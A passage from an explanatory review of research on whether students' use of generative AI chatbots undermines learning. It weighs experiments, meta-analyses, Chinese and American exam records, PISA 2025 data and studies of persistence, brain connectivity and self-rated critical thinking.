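| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, references | 65 undergraduates | Creating references | References, 14 days later | −1.30 SD |

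How much students learn seems to depend largely on whether the chatbot did the task they were later tested on. The Turkish exam tested students on the kinds of problem that the chatbot had just solved for them, and the reference trial did much the same. At Middlebury, the chatbot could draft the essay, but the multiple-choice test was about the topic. A student who lets ChatGPT write her paragraph on carbon capture misses some practice in writing, but she can still learn how carbon capture works by reading about it. Even the Middlebury students who mostly had the chatbot write for them did no worse on the tests than students without AI. Their second essays were also no worse, contrary to what we would expect from this explanation, though a single session may be too short to affect how well an undergraduate writes.

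How people use the time a chatbot saves them probably matters too. The Middlebury students apparently spent it on the topic. The programmers were told to work as quickly as possible, which makes sense at work but is a poor way to learn. In Türkiye, students spent 13% longer with the chatbot that withheld answers than with the plain one.

The delay before the test doesn't explain why some experiments found losses and others found gains. Losses appeared within the same session and after two weeks, while a gain appeared both immediately and after a week. If missed practice was the main problem in Türkiye, the gap between students who had used the chatbot and those who hadn't should have widened over the following days, but the study measured only short-term results.

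The experiments also differ in what the students without a chatbot did. In Turkey, they watched a teacher solve examples, then used a textbook and problems designed to prepare them for the exam, which is a good way to learn maths. At Middlebury, they had half an hour to learn an unfamiliar technical subject using Google, Wikipedia and a short reading, so a chatbot's clear explanations had more to add. The Middlebury students were also strong, with an average score of 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The quarter with the lowest SAT scores gained almost nothing from the chatbot.

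Most of these researchers say, more or less, that the effect depends on how people use the chatbot, but the evidence for that is mostly correlational. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. When help was cheaper, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the last round. The first round gave the researchers a measure of ability, but people who were struggling with the puzzles still had more reason to ask, so asking for help may not have caused the worse results. The better evidence comes from Türkiye, where researchers randomly assigned students to chatbots. Students who could get answers scored about 5 points lower in the exam than students who could get only hints, though part of that gap might be due to the accuracy of the hints-only chatbot.

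None of these experiments gave people more than a few hours with a chatbot. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a comparison that lasted a semester. Christian Rojas, an economist there, taught the same antitrust course to two classes back to back and encouraged 29 students in one of them to use AI in a structured way. Those students were more engaged and confident, but their exam scores were about the same as the other class's. With classes this small, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

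### What the pooled results are worth

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, which should reduce the effect of chance. The most influential one on this subject turned out to be unreliable. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance and a moderate one on higher-order thinking. In *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (404 Media, 2026), Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, said that people had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. Many who shared it took it as some of the first hard evidence that ChatGPT helps students learn.

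The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, retracted it in April 2026. The editor's *Retraction Note* says this was because "discrepancies in the meta‑analysis" had undermined confidence in its validity and conclusions, but does not explain what the discrepancies were. The note credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising the concerns and says Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's messages.

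Ilkka Tuomi, who writes about evidence in education policy, found that some of the studies in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals (predatory journals publish nearly anything for a fee). He also found that Wang and Fan had copied the search terms of an earlier meta-analysis, including its spelling mistakes. Williamson doubted that dozens of good studies could have been designed, run, reviewed and published in the two and a half years since ChatGPT came out. If most of the studies compare a class that had an exciting new tool with one that did not, and test students while they still have the tool, adding more of them makes the average look more precise but doesn't correct it.

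Publication bias also makes the average of published studies too high, because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. Statisticians can look for signs of this bias, such as small studies reporting suspiciously large effects. František Bartoš and colleagues checked Wang and Fan's data for these signs six days after the paper appeared. They concluded that the data gave no evidence of an effect after adjusting for the bias, but their reanalysis received much less attention than the original paper.

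*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by P. E. O'Neill that found serious faults in all 14 of the peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education it examined. The paper also cites a 2026 meta-analysis of science and technology subjects by Boolzen and colleagues, in which the effect was only 0.076 SD after correction for publication bias.

*LLAMA LIMA* is an attempt to do better for mathematics. It is a "living" meta-analysis, in which Strohmaier and colleagues search for new studies every two months, redo the calculation and publish a new version, so they can correct mistakes as well as add data. For the sixth version, from November 2026, they removed one study because they had misclassified its control group, and another because it used a different team's data without acknowledgement.

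That version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. It estimates that generative AI improves mathematics learning by 0.52 SD, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.72. A gain of that size would move an average student past about 20 of every 100 classmates. The estimate is down from 0.57 in the previous version but higher than in the first, from January 2026. Strohmaier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but when they adjusted for possible bias, the plausible range extended down to zero.

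The loss in Türkiye is consistent with this average because results vary greatly between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Strohmaier and colleagues estimate, nearly one in five would be negative. In most of the studies, somebody had adapted the AI or its output for teaching, and in several, the AI helped the teacher, so the average mostly doesn't describe a student alone with ChatGPT. The estimated effect was 0.68 SD where AI was added to a teacher's lessons, 0.09 SD where it replaced the teacher, and 0.21 SD where neither group had a teacher. The last two estimates are compatible with no effect.

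Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign students to groups at random. The 12 that randomised individual students gave a lower estimate, 0.35 SD. Only three studies tested students after a delay, so the overall figure is weak evidence of what students remember. Across the studies, the effect was about 0.14 SD larger for each doubling of the hours students spent with AI. If harm built up with use, the effect should have shrunk. This suggests that it doesn't build up, at least in planned lessons, though the longer programmes may also have been better.

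Contractor and Reyes made a smaller comparison that bears more directly on dependence. They collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, across several subjects, in which students had AI while learning and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.18 SD. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student, and gains often from tools designed to coach, including purpose-built tutors. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant differences by discipline, type of task, length of study or version of the model. That may only be because those categories don't capture how students used the AI. "Problem solving", for instance, includes both students who solved the problems themselves and students who watched a chatbot solve them.

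## What do exam records show since chatbots spread?

Unlike most of the experiments, exam records can show how students do over years of using any chatbot however they like. But researchers did not assign these students to use chatbots, so they have to rule out other reasons for a change in marks. A study of Chinese schools and a study of an American maths platform both found that after chatbots arrived, students did better on unsupervised work and worse in supervised exams. The estimated drop in exam performance was several times as large in the Chinese study as in the American one.

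### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China. In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked the pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% said they used it. The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, going back as far as September 2022. Pupils did the homework on an online platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

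The study uses difference-in-differences, grouping users by the month they started. For a pupil who started using a chatbot in March 2024, the researchers compare the change in her marks since February 2024 with the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. Before the users started, the two groups' marks followed the same trend, as the method requires, and their average exam marks differed by about 0.2%.

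About six months after starting, users scored 18% higher on homework than they otherwise would have, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their monthly exam marks had fallen by 20%. (All these percentages are relative to the average mark of pupils who were not using AI.)

China also has two entrance exams, one for senior high school and one for college. They matter far more to pupils than the monthly exams, cover several years of material, and are set and graded by outside experts. AI users scored only about 5 to 7% lower on these, depending on the method. But among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated loss was 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam.

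Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slow growth of the loss to what the exams cover. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material for an exam in June. A pupil who started two years earlier had studied much more of it with a chatbot available. The chatbot could therefore do the same harm every month, without pupils relying on it more and more, and the loss measured by the entrance exam would still grow. In the monthly exams, the loss levelled off after about six months.

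### Fast homework and low marks

Pupils who didn't use AI generally averaged at least 50 minutes per homework assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% averaged less than that, quicker than even the fastest non-users. Their homework scores were high, at about the level that chatbots reach on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues take this as a sign that pupils outsourced their homework, which may be how the loss came about. They did not see what pupils typed into the chatbots, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for homework so quick and so good.

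AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment got about the same exam marks as non-users who spent that long. They also got higher homework scores, so they were probably using AI for it. Their exam marks had been about average before they started using AI, which makes it less likely that they were just the strongest pupils.

Pupils chose how long to spend, so the comparison can't establish that they can use chatbots safely if they keep putting in the time. Some of those who spent longer may have had parents supervising them, and others may have known how to use a chatbot to learn. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if outsourcers lack that knowledge, making them spend an extra 20 minutes with the chatbot may achieve nothing.

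The missing homework time also looks too small to explain the loss by itself. Pupils cut between two and three hours a week from 42 to 44 hours of lessons and homework, which is 5 or 6% of their study time, but lost 20% of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study because it is a form of retrieval practice. Pupils who skip it may also take in less of the next lesson, and those who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other work too. These explanations are reasonable, but the study does not test them.

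Pupils who used AI more lost more, from 5% for those who reported up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. We would expect this if AI caused the loss, but pupils who are giving up on school might also use it most. Younger pupils lost more than older ones (24% against 17%), perhaps because teachers in the senior schools supervised more of the work. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they used AI for longer. The third of pupils with the best marks before AI lost 24%, while the weakest third lost 16%.

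### Is a loss this large believable?

A fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average marks. A typical pupil who lost that much would drop below about 92% of comparable pupils. The figure is this large partly because it uses each pupil's average over seven to nine subjects. A pupil who is weak in English may be strong in physics, so these averages lie closer together than marks in any one subject, and a fall of the same size is more standard deviations. Most education studies use the spread within a subject, and on that scale the losses are about half as large, with a loss of 0.84 standard deviations in maths.

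That is still a very large loss. Strömberg and colleagues say their result is similar in size to the 17% loss in the Turkish experiment, but in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in maths is more than four times the Turkish one. A larger effect is not surprising, because the Chinese pupils had months of exposure instead of a few lessons, but one this large needs strong evidence.

The study depends on pupils remembering when they started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if pupils had given dates that were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, which did not happen. They add that dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly, but it would reach the same size. This is a good answer to random errors, but it doesn't deal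 with pupils who can't remember and settle on the term when school started going badly, since that would line up the start of AI use with the fall in marks.

Strömberg and colleagues tracked how the loss changed over the years by comparing pupils who had been using AI for exactly five months. The loss shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. It also shrank within a single group of pupils who said they had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain it. The researchers think pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

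ChatGPT came out only in late November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, in August 2023. Pupils who had used AI for five months in early 2023 must have started in autumn 2022, when they had very little to use. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that the systems available then were more limited, yet they find the largest loss among these pupils. If these pupils misremembered and really started later, AI can't explain why their marks fell in early 2023. The shrinking penalty is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. The early dates also cast some doubt on the entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24%, which come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023.

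The losses by subject are also puzzling. They averaged 27% in the social sciences, about 22% in maths and the sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. If missing foundations were the main problem, marks should have fallen more in maths than in subjects whose topics can be learned separately, such as geography. Pupils also used AI most for maths (66%) and English (55%), while only 30 to 40% used it for each of the other subjects. Suppose 40% of all pupils, or half of the AI users, used it for politics. If only they lost marks in politics, they would have to lose more than half their marks for the average AI user to lose 27%. Either outsourcing homework in one subject does great harm in others, or pupils under-reported their use, or something besides homework was lowering these pupils' marks.

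A pupil who falls ill or loses interest in school may turn to a chatbot and do worse in exams without the chatbot causing the lower marks. Strömberg and colleagues answer that marks rarely fall so sharply when pupils aren't using AI. They found only five pupils whose marks fell by more than 20% over six months while they were not using it. Illness and boredom must have been about as common in 2022 as in 2025, so they can't explain a fall of that size among thousands of users.

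The researchers also checked whether users affected non-users, for example by leading teachers to set easier exams. On exams that were the same across the county, the loss was about 23%, and non-users' marks did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

These are strong replies, and the whole pattern would be unlikely without chatbots. The study is good evidence that many pupils in this county outsourced their homework and learned less as a result. The size of the loss is much less certain, given the problems with the early dates and the subjects. The data are also surprisingly tidy, because hardly any non-users averaged less than 50 minutes, even though teenagers rushed their homework or copied it from friends long before chatbots. Another team should check the raw records before anyone relies on the 20% figure.

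### Word problems and graphs

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that serves more than four million students a year. Researchers can use such records to study students' behaviour without relying on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by some of the same researchers, more than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it.

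The method compares two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. In ALEKS's graphing problems, the student has to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen, so there is no text to paste. A change unrelated to chatbots, such as the pandemic or a redesign of the platform, should have affected both kinds of problem. Chatbot use should have reduced the time students spent on word problems relative to graphing problems.

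A set of 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 shows how long students spent working through problems. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, compared with graphing problems. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten years old and have less freedom to use chatbots. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graphing problems, so the fall did not continue an earlier trend.

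To test whether students had become quicker because they were better at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues used a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a student can take. Some students take it under supervision and others take it alone. The time spent on word problems fell by 12% compared with graph problems among students who took the test alone, but did not change among those who were supervised. If students had become more efficient, they should have been quicker in both settings.

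The test adapts its questions to how well each student is doing. To check whether students knew less, the researchers therefore used only the one extra question, out of the 30 in each test, that the system picks at random. That left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. Over the 11 quarters, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% compared with graphing problems. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

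The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. If 80% of students get a question right, the odds are 4. A 25% fall would reduce the odds to 3 and the share of students who get it right to 75%, a drop of only five percentage points. In an unsupervised test, an 85% rise in the odds would take the same population from 80% to about 88%.

Some press reports described a fall from 80% to 60%, a figure that does not appear in the text by Rismanchian and colleagues. Such a fall would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of more than 60%, which is well outside their plausible range of 2 to 44%. Starting from 80%, that range corresponds to anything from almost no loss to a loss of about 11 points. The press figure may come from their chart of raw yearly averages, which, unlike their main estimate, does not subtract changes in the graphing problems.

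By a standard conversion, a 25% fall in the odds is about 0.16 SD, close to the Turkish result and far below the Chinese one. But that figure averages over everyone who took the test, including students who never used a chatbot. If half of the test-takers had used one to do their practice, the loss per user would be about twice as large.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation they can identify fits the whole pattern. The evidence that students paste word problems into chatbots is very strong, but the evidence that they know less as a result is weaker. It rests on a few thousand answers to 66 questions, and the result is only just statistically significant. The practice records and the placement test also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got questions wrong.

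A decline in reading could also explain part of the result. Weaker readers would do worse on word problems than on graphs, and chatbot use would hide this in unsupervised tests. Reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, both in the United States and on average across the OECD, according to *Insights and Interpretations* (Schleicher, 2026), an overview of the OECD's international tests. Reading was already getting worse before ChatGPT, but Rismanchian and colleagues found no relative decline in performance on word problems in that period, which counts against this explanation. However, their data on right and wrong answers go back only to 2020.

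Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company could benefit if colleges decide they need supervised tests or problems that are hard for chatbots. But the study also suggests that ALEKS may credit students with knowledge they don't have, which is bad publicity for the product.

### What 15-year-olds told PISA

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, maths and reading every few years. The 2025 round covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, and was the first to ask students how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. Only 14% of students in OECD countries said they never or almost never used them for it. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* gives the OECD averages for each purpose students used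 chatbots for. The comparisons of science scores come from *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the OECD's results.

| What students used a chatbot for | At least once or twice a week | How science scores compared |
|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 45.5% | Weekly users about level with non-users; daily and occasional users lower |
| Researching a new topic | 31.2% | Non-users highest; moderate users ahead of rare and daily users |
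| Summarising a text they had to read | 29.7% | Non-users highest; moderate users ahead of rare and daily users |
| Drafting a written assignment | 28.8% | Non-users highest; moderate users less clearly ahead of the rest |

For the three specific tasks, students who did not use a chatbot scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap the OECD equates with about a year of schooling. The results differed for the more general use "to help me learn", which fits the idea that chatbots do harm when they replace the work but not when they explain it. But "to help me learn" is broad enough to include getting answers to homework.

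The gap also varies between countries. Schleicher reports that students who used a chatbot to draft assignments at least weekly scored 29 points lower than their classmates in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. If drafting with a chatbot always did serious harm, it would be surprising for the most frequent users to score higher anywhere. Perhaps the keenest students take up chatbots in some countries and struggling students take them up in others.

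PISA can't settle whether chatbots lower students' scores, because it tests each student only once. If the students who asked a chatbot to write their essays were already 20 points behind, PISA would show a 20-point gap even if the chatbot had done them no harm. The Chinese researchers, by contrast, could look at pupils' marks from before they started using chatbots. PISA also relies on students' own reports of how much they use chatbots.

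Students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, and poorer students usually score lower, so comparing students from similar families should widen the gap rather than narrow it. Heavy users aren't simply bored with school, since daily users reported more curiosity than occasional users. Students' earlier marks would be much more useful for explaining the gap than either of these facts.

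About six in ten students said that their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. Among them, those who used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than non-users and occasional users. The OECD suggests that teaching students to be critical of AI could help. But better-off students were more likely to have had such lessons, and the OECD notes in a footnote to the chapter that, on average, the lessons made no difference to scores once it accounted for the background of students and schools.

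Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence. Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but differences in use account for only 16% of the variation in scores. Singapore has high use and high scores, while Japan and Estonia score well with much less use. The OECD also suggests that weaker school systems may have adopted AI faster in the hope of catching up.

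### Have average scores fallen?

If chatbots were doing as much harm everywhere as they seem to have done in the Chinese county, national averages should have dropped sharply. PISA scores, which have a standard deviation (SD) of about 100 points, allow a rough check. If the 46% of students who use a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn had each lost 0.7 SD, which is about what the Chinese monthly exams suggest for a single subject, the OECD average would have fallen by about 32 points.

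Between 2022 and 2025, scores fell by 3 points in science, 9 in maths and 14 in reading. Even those falls may have little to do with chatbots. Schleicher notes that scores were dropping in many countries long before chatbots spread, and that earlier tests of nine- and ten-year-olds had foreshadowed most of the recent falls in reading. Recovery from the pandemic could have hidden some of the damage, but only a remarkable recovery could have hidden most of a 32-point fall.

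PISA is more like the Chinese entrance exams, though, since it covers skills that students build over years. The average loss on those exams was about 0.2 SD on the single-subject scale, which would lower the OECD average by about 10 points. The maths and reading results are consistent with a loss of that size, but the science result is much less consistent with it.

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) finds no meaningful effect on average high-school test scores in either direction. The paper identifies areas where students relied heavily on ChatGPT by how much activity dropped in the summers of 2023 and 2024, because use falls most during the holidays in places where students account for much of it.

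Area-wide averages count against large and widespread harm in the first two years, but they can hide big losses among some students. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average mark in the county they studied by only 3.4% by June 2024, because most pupils had not yet started using it. A year later, with 80% of pupils using it, their estimate was 9.9%.

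## Do thinking habits weaken, or only knowledge of the subject?

A pupil who fails a chemistry exam after a chatbot has done her homework for a year may just not know the chemistry. Or she may have lost the habit of working at hard problems, in which case her maths and history will probably suffer too. Her teacher can't tell which from the mark alone, and teaching her the chemistry again will do little good if she now gives up after thirty seconds.

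There is much less evidence that chatbots weaken general thinking habits than that they can leave students knowing less about a subject. Some experiments suggest that people give up more readily just after losing access to an AI assistant. The other evidence comes mainly from a small brain-recording study and from surveys in which people describe their own thinking.

### Is critical thinking one skill?

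Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, has long argued that critical thinking is not a single ability, though warnings about its decline often treat it as one that a bad habit could damage in every subject. In an article on the website Reading Rockets, he contrasts it with riding a bicycle, which people can do anywhere once they have learned. A student can learn that she ought to look at an issue from several perspectives, but to do so for the outbreak of the First World War, she has to know what Austria and Russia wanted. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner takes much the same view.

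Other people who have reviewed the research largely agree that thinking skills depend on knowledge of the subject. The American broadcaster KQED reports that students find it very hard to apply critical thinking skills from one subject to another, even between sciences. Chalkbeat's *In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically* (2026) describes a National Research Council panel on how schools could teach "21st century skills", which concluded in its 2012 report that such skills are specific to a field and intertwined with knowledge of it.

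In his 2019 paper *How to teach critical thinking*, Willingham says that teaching critical thinking explicitly has brought benefits in several subjects. But he finds mixed evidence on whether students can apply what they learn from one problem to another, according to a summary by the education department that commissioned the paper.

If Willingham is right, there may be no general faculty of critical thinking for chatbots to damage. But a pupil who learns less in eight subjects will also think less well in them, and to her teachers that would look just like a general decline. Exam losses like those in the Chinese county, which appeared in every group of subjects, could have this effect without changing any general habit of thinking.

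Some parts of thinking could still weaken in every subject at once. In the American Federation of Teachers' *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, Willingham says that critical thinking has to be self-directed as well as effective. What makes it effective varies from field to field. But a student who knows enough to check an answer might not bother, and she might stop checking in every subject. Her persistence could weaken across subjects in the same way.

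Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing students in a different subject from the one they used a chatbot for. For example, students could use a chatbot for history and then try a logic puzzle unaided. If they gave up on the puzzle sooner than students who had done the history without one, missing knowledge of history could not be the reason. But the main experiment on persistence tested people on the same kind of problem they had just been doing with AI.

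### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. In the first, people solved fraction problems that started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and became harder. About half of them had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one immediately. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

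This first experiment screened participants in a flawed way. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass without knowing any fractions. The researchers dropped 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which probably left the AI group with more weak participants and made the gap look too large.

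The second experiment corrected this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared. The control group also got a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, and lost it at the same point as the AI group. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT. People answered one question alone, then five with or without AI, then three more alone. In the results below, the AI group comes first in each pair:

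| Experiment | People analysed | Solved at the end, without AI | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% against 74% (−0.45 SD) | 20% against 11% (+0.27 SD) |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% against 77% (−0.20 SD) | 10% against 7% (+0.10 SD) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% against 89% (−0.42 SD) | 8% against 1% (+0.42 SD) |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that it also gave up more often is weaker, because chance could explain the difference in skipping in the corrected fractions experiment, the largest of the three. Combining that experiment with the reading one, weighted by precision, gives an increase in skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations, which is small but probably real.

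Skipped questions account for only part of the lost marks. In the corrected experiment, the AI group got about 79% of attempted fraction problems right, compared with about 83% for the control group. For attempted reading questions, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

Liu and colleagues describe skipping as a clear measure of persistence, "independent of ability", because a wrong answer carried no penalty. This seems too strong, since people are readier to skip problems they find hard, and the control group had just practised fractions for ten minutes. Some of the extra skipping could therefore come from missed practice. For the reading questions, lower effort seems a more natural explanation, since answering five of them is unlikely to make an adult a much better reader.

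But a drop in effort over three questions doesn't show that people have lost a habit. Someone who has been getting answers from AI, and suddenly has to work for the same payment, may just be annoyed. Liu and colleagues suggest the effect could last longer, because people who get used to AI finishing tasks in seconds may come to find ordinary work slow. People who never struggle through a problem may also fail to discover what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't test either.

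Harm seemed to be concentrated among people who asked for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group in the corrected fractions experiment, and at the end they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This suggests that hints may be safe but does not establish it.

The results for people who ignored the AI are a reason to treat these comparisons with caution. These people, the remaining 12%, solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which also worked without AI, solved only 77%. The two groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. So people who turned down the AI's answers were apparently keener or more able in some way that the easy problems didn't show, and people who asked for answers may have been less so. Liu and colleagues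 accept that the comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect.

### What the electrodes recorded

A more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), looked for a change in the brain itself by recording the brain activity of 54 students as they wrote essays. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* describes the set-up. The students came from universities around Boston and had 20 minutes to answer questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another 18 used Google without AI-generated answers, and the rest had no tools. Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions and stayed in the same group for all three.

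The students wore electrode caps that measured tiny changes in voltage at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers looked for statistical links between the signals at different electrodes. They call these links connectivity and treat them as a sign of how parts of the brain are working together. Overall, connectivity was strongest in the students who used no tools, weaker in those who used Google and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

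People find it harder to recall sentences they didn't compose (the generation effect), so the students' trouble with quoting is not very surprising. It suggests that they had taken in less of their essays' wording, but not that they had become worse at remembering or writing.

A fourth session, with only 18 students, came closer to testing whether habits had changed. Students who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written unaided now used it. Brain connectivity rose in the former ChatGPT users, but not to the level of students who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

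There are other explanations for the result. The students who had always worked unaided had already practised writing without help under the same conditions. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that everyone in the last session was returning to a topic they had written about before, which may require different thinking from writing about a new topic. He also noted that connectivity rose in the students who switched to ChatGPT, the opposite of what one might expect.

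Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise more basic problems. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna's team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if there were no real differences, about 50 of every 1,000 such tests would look significant by the usual standard. Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the team had consistently corrected for this.

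The recall results have problems too. The study reports in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted their final essays more accurately than the students who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another it reports the reverse. Stanković and colleagues also point out that students with Google could quote their essays about as well as students with no tools. If recall fell as people handed over more work to tools, the Google group should have done somewhat worse. The interviewers asked students about the arguments in their essays, which would have tested understanding better than quoting a sentence, but the study does not report the answers.

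Press coverage and social media posts presented the "Your Brain on ChatGPT" study as showing brain damage. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that it did not show "some brain rot or brain damage". Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists to avoid both phrases, along with "dumb" and "harm".

They are right to object, because connectivity changes with what a person is doing. Leg muscles are less active in a lift than on the stairs, but that doesn't mean they are injured. Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity can mean someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifts of attention or less motivation.

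The study's definition of a connection makes the results even harder to interpret. According to Stanković and colleagues, the study counted a link between two electrodes only if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so the count does not show how active anyone's brain was overall. EEG also has trouble locating activity deep in the brain, such as in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, acknowledges this and describes the findings as preliminary.

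To find a lasting change, researchers would need recordings of the same people writing unaided before and after a period of using chatbots, and similar recordings of people who never used chatbots. The ChatGPT group used ChatGPT from its first essay, so there was no earlier unaided essay to compare with its last one.

### What people say about their own thinking

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. People who said they used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores.

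Gerlich gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures don't rise or fall together. If the first figure is right, differences in AI use would account for about 24% of the variation in scores, and if the second is right, about 46%. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a duplicated table, but the corrected paper still contains both figures.

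A bigger problem is that the critical thinking scores are self-ratings. The survey's eight critical thinking questions ask people, for instance, how often they compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Gerlich says that his questions draw partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but in that test people work through 50 questions, many of them about realistic situations. A gullible person may be very confident, and a careful person who uses AI every day may give herself a low score because she has noticed how seldom she checks it.

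Some of the survey items are about whether people question the output of AI tools, so they partly measure trust in AI. The questions about AI use give virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so the survey is not specifically about chatbots. Nearly half of the respondents had doctorates, which makes them a poor guide to school pupils.

Even with a perfect test, the correlation could arise because weaker thinkers use AI more. Suppose 30 of 100 careful thinkers use a chatbot every day, and 70 of 100 careless ones do. Then 70% of the daily users are careless, compared with 30% of everyone else. A survey would find a strong link between chatbot use and careless thinking, even though the chatbot had not changed how anyone thinks.

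AI use and critical thinking could also both depend on a third factor, such as age. Younger people in Gerlich's sample used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but they might have rated it lower even if AI did not exist. His main regression, a method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, includes education but does not list age. Gerlich also calculates that offloading accounts for more than half of the link between AI use and critical thinking, but to do so he assumes that AI use comes first. He acknowledges that he relied on self-reports and that his sample may be biased, and he calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

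Delegating work to chatbots could weaken students' skills, and weaker skills could lead them to delegate more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) mentions researchers who surveyed 299 science and technology students and proposed this cycle. *Student interaction with ChatGPT can promote complex critical thinking skills* (Suriano, Plebe and colleagues, 2025), a study of 213 Italian students, takes the more hopeful view stated in its title.

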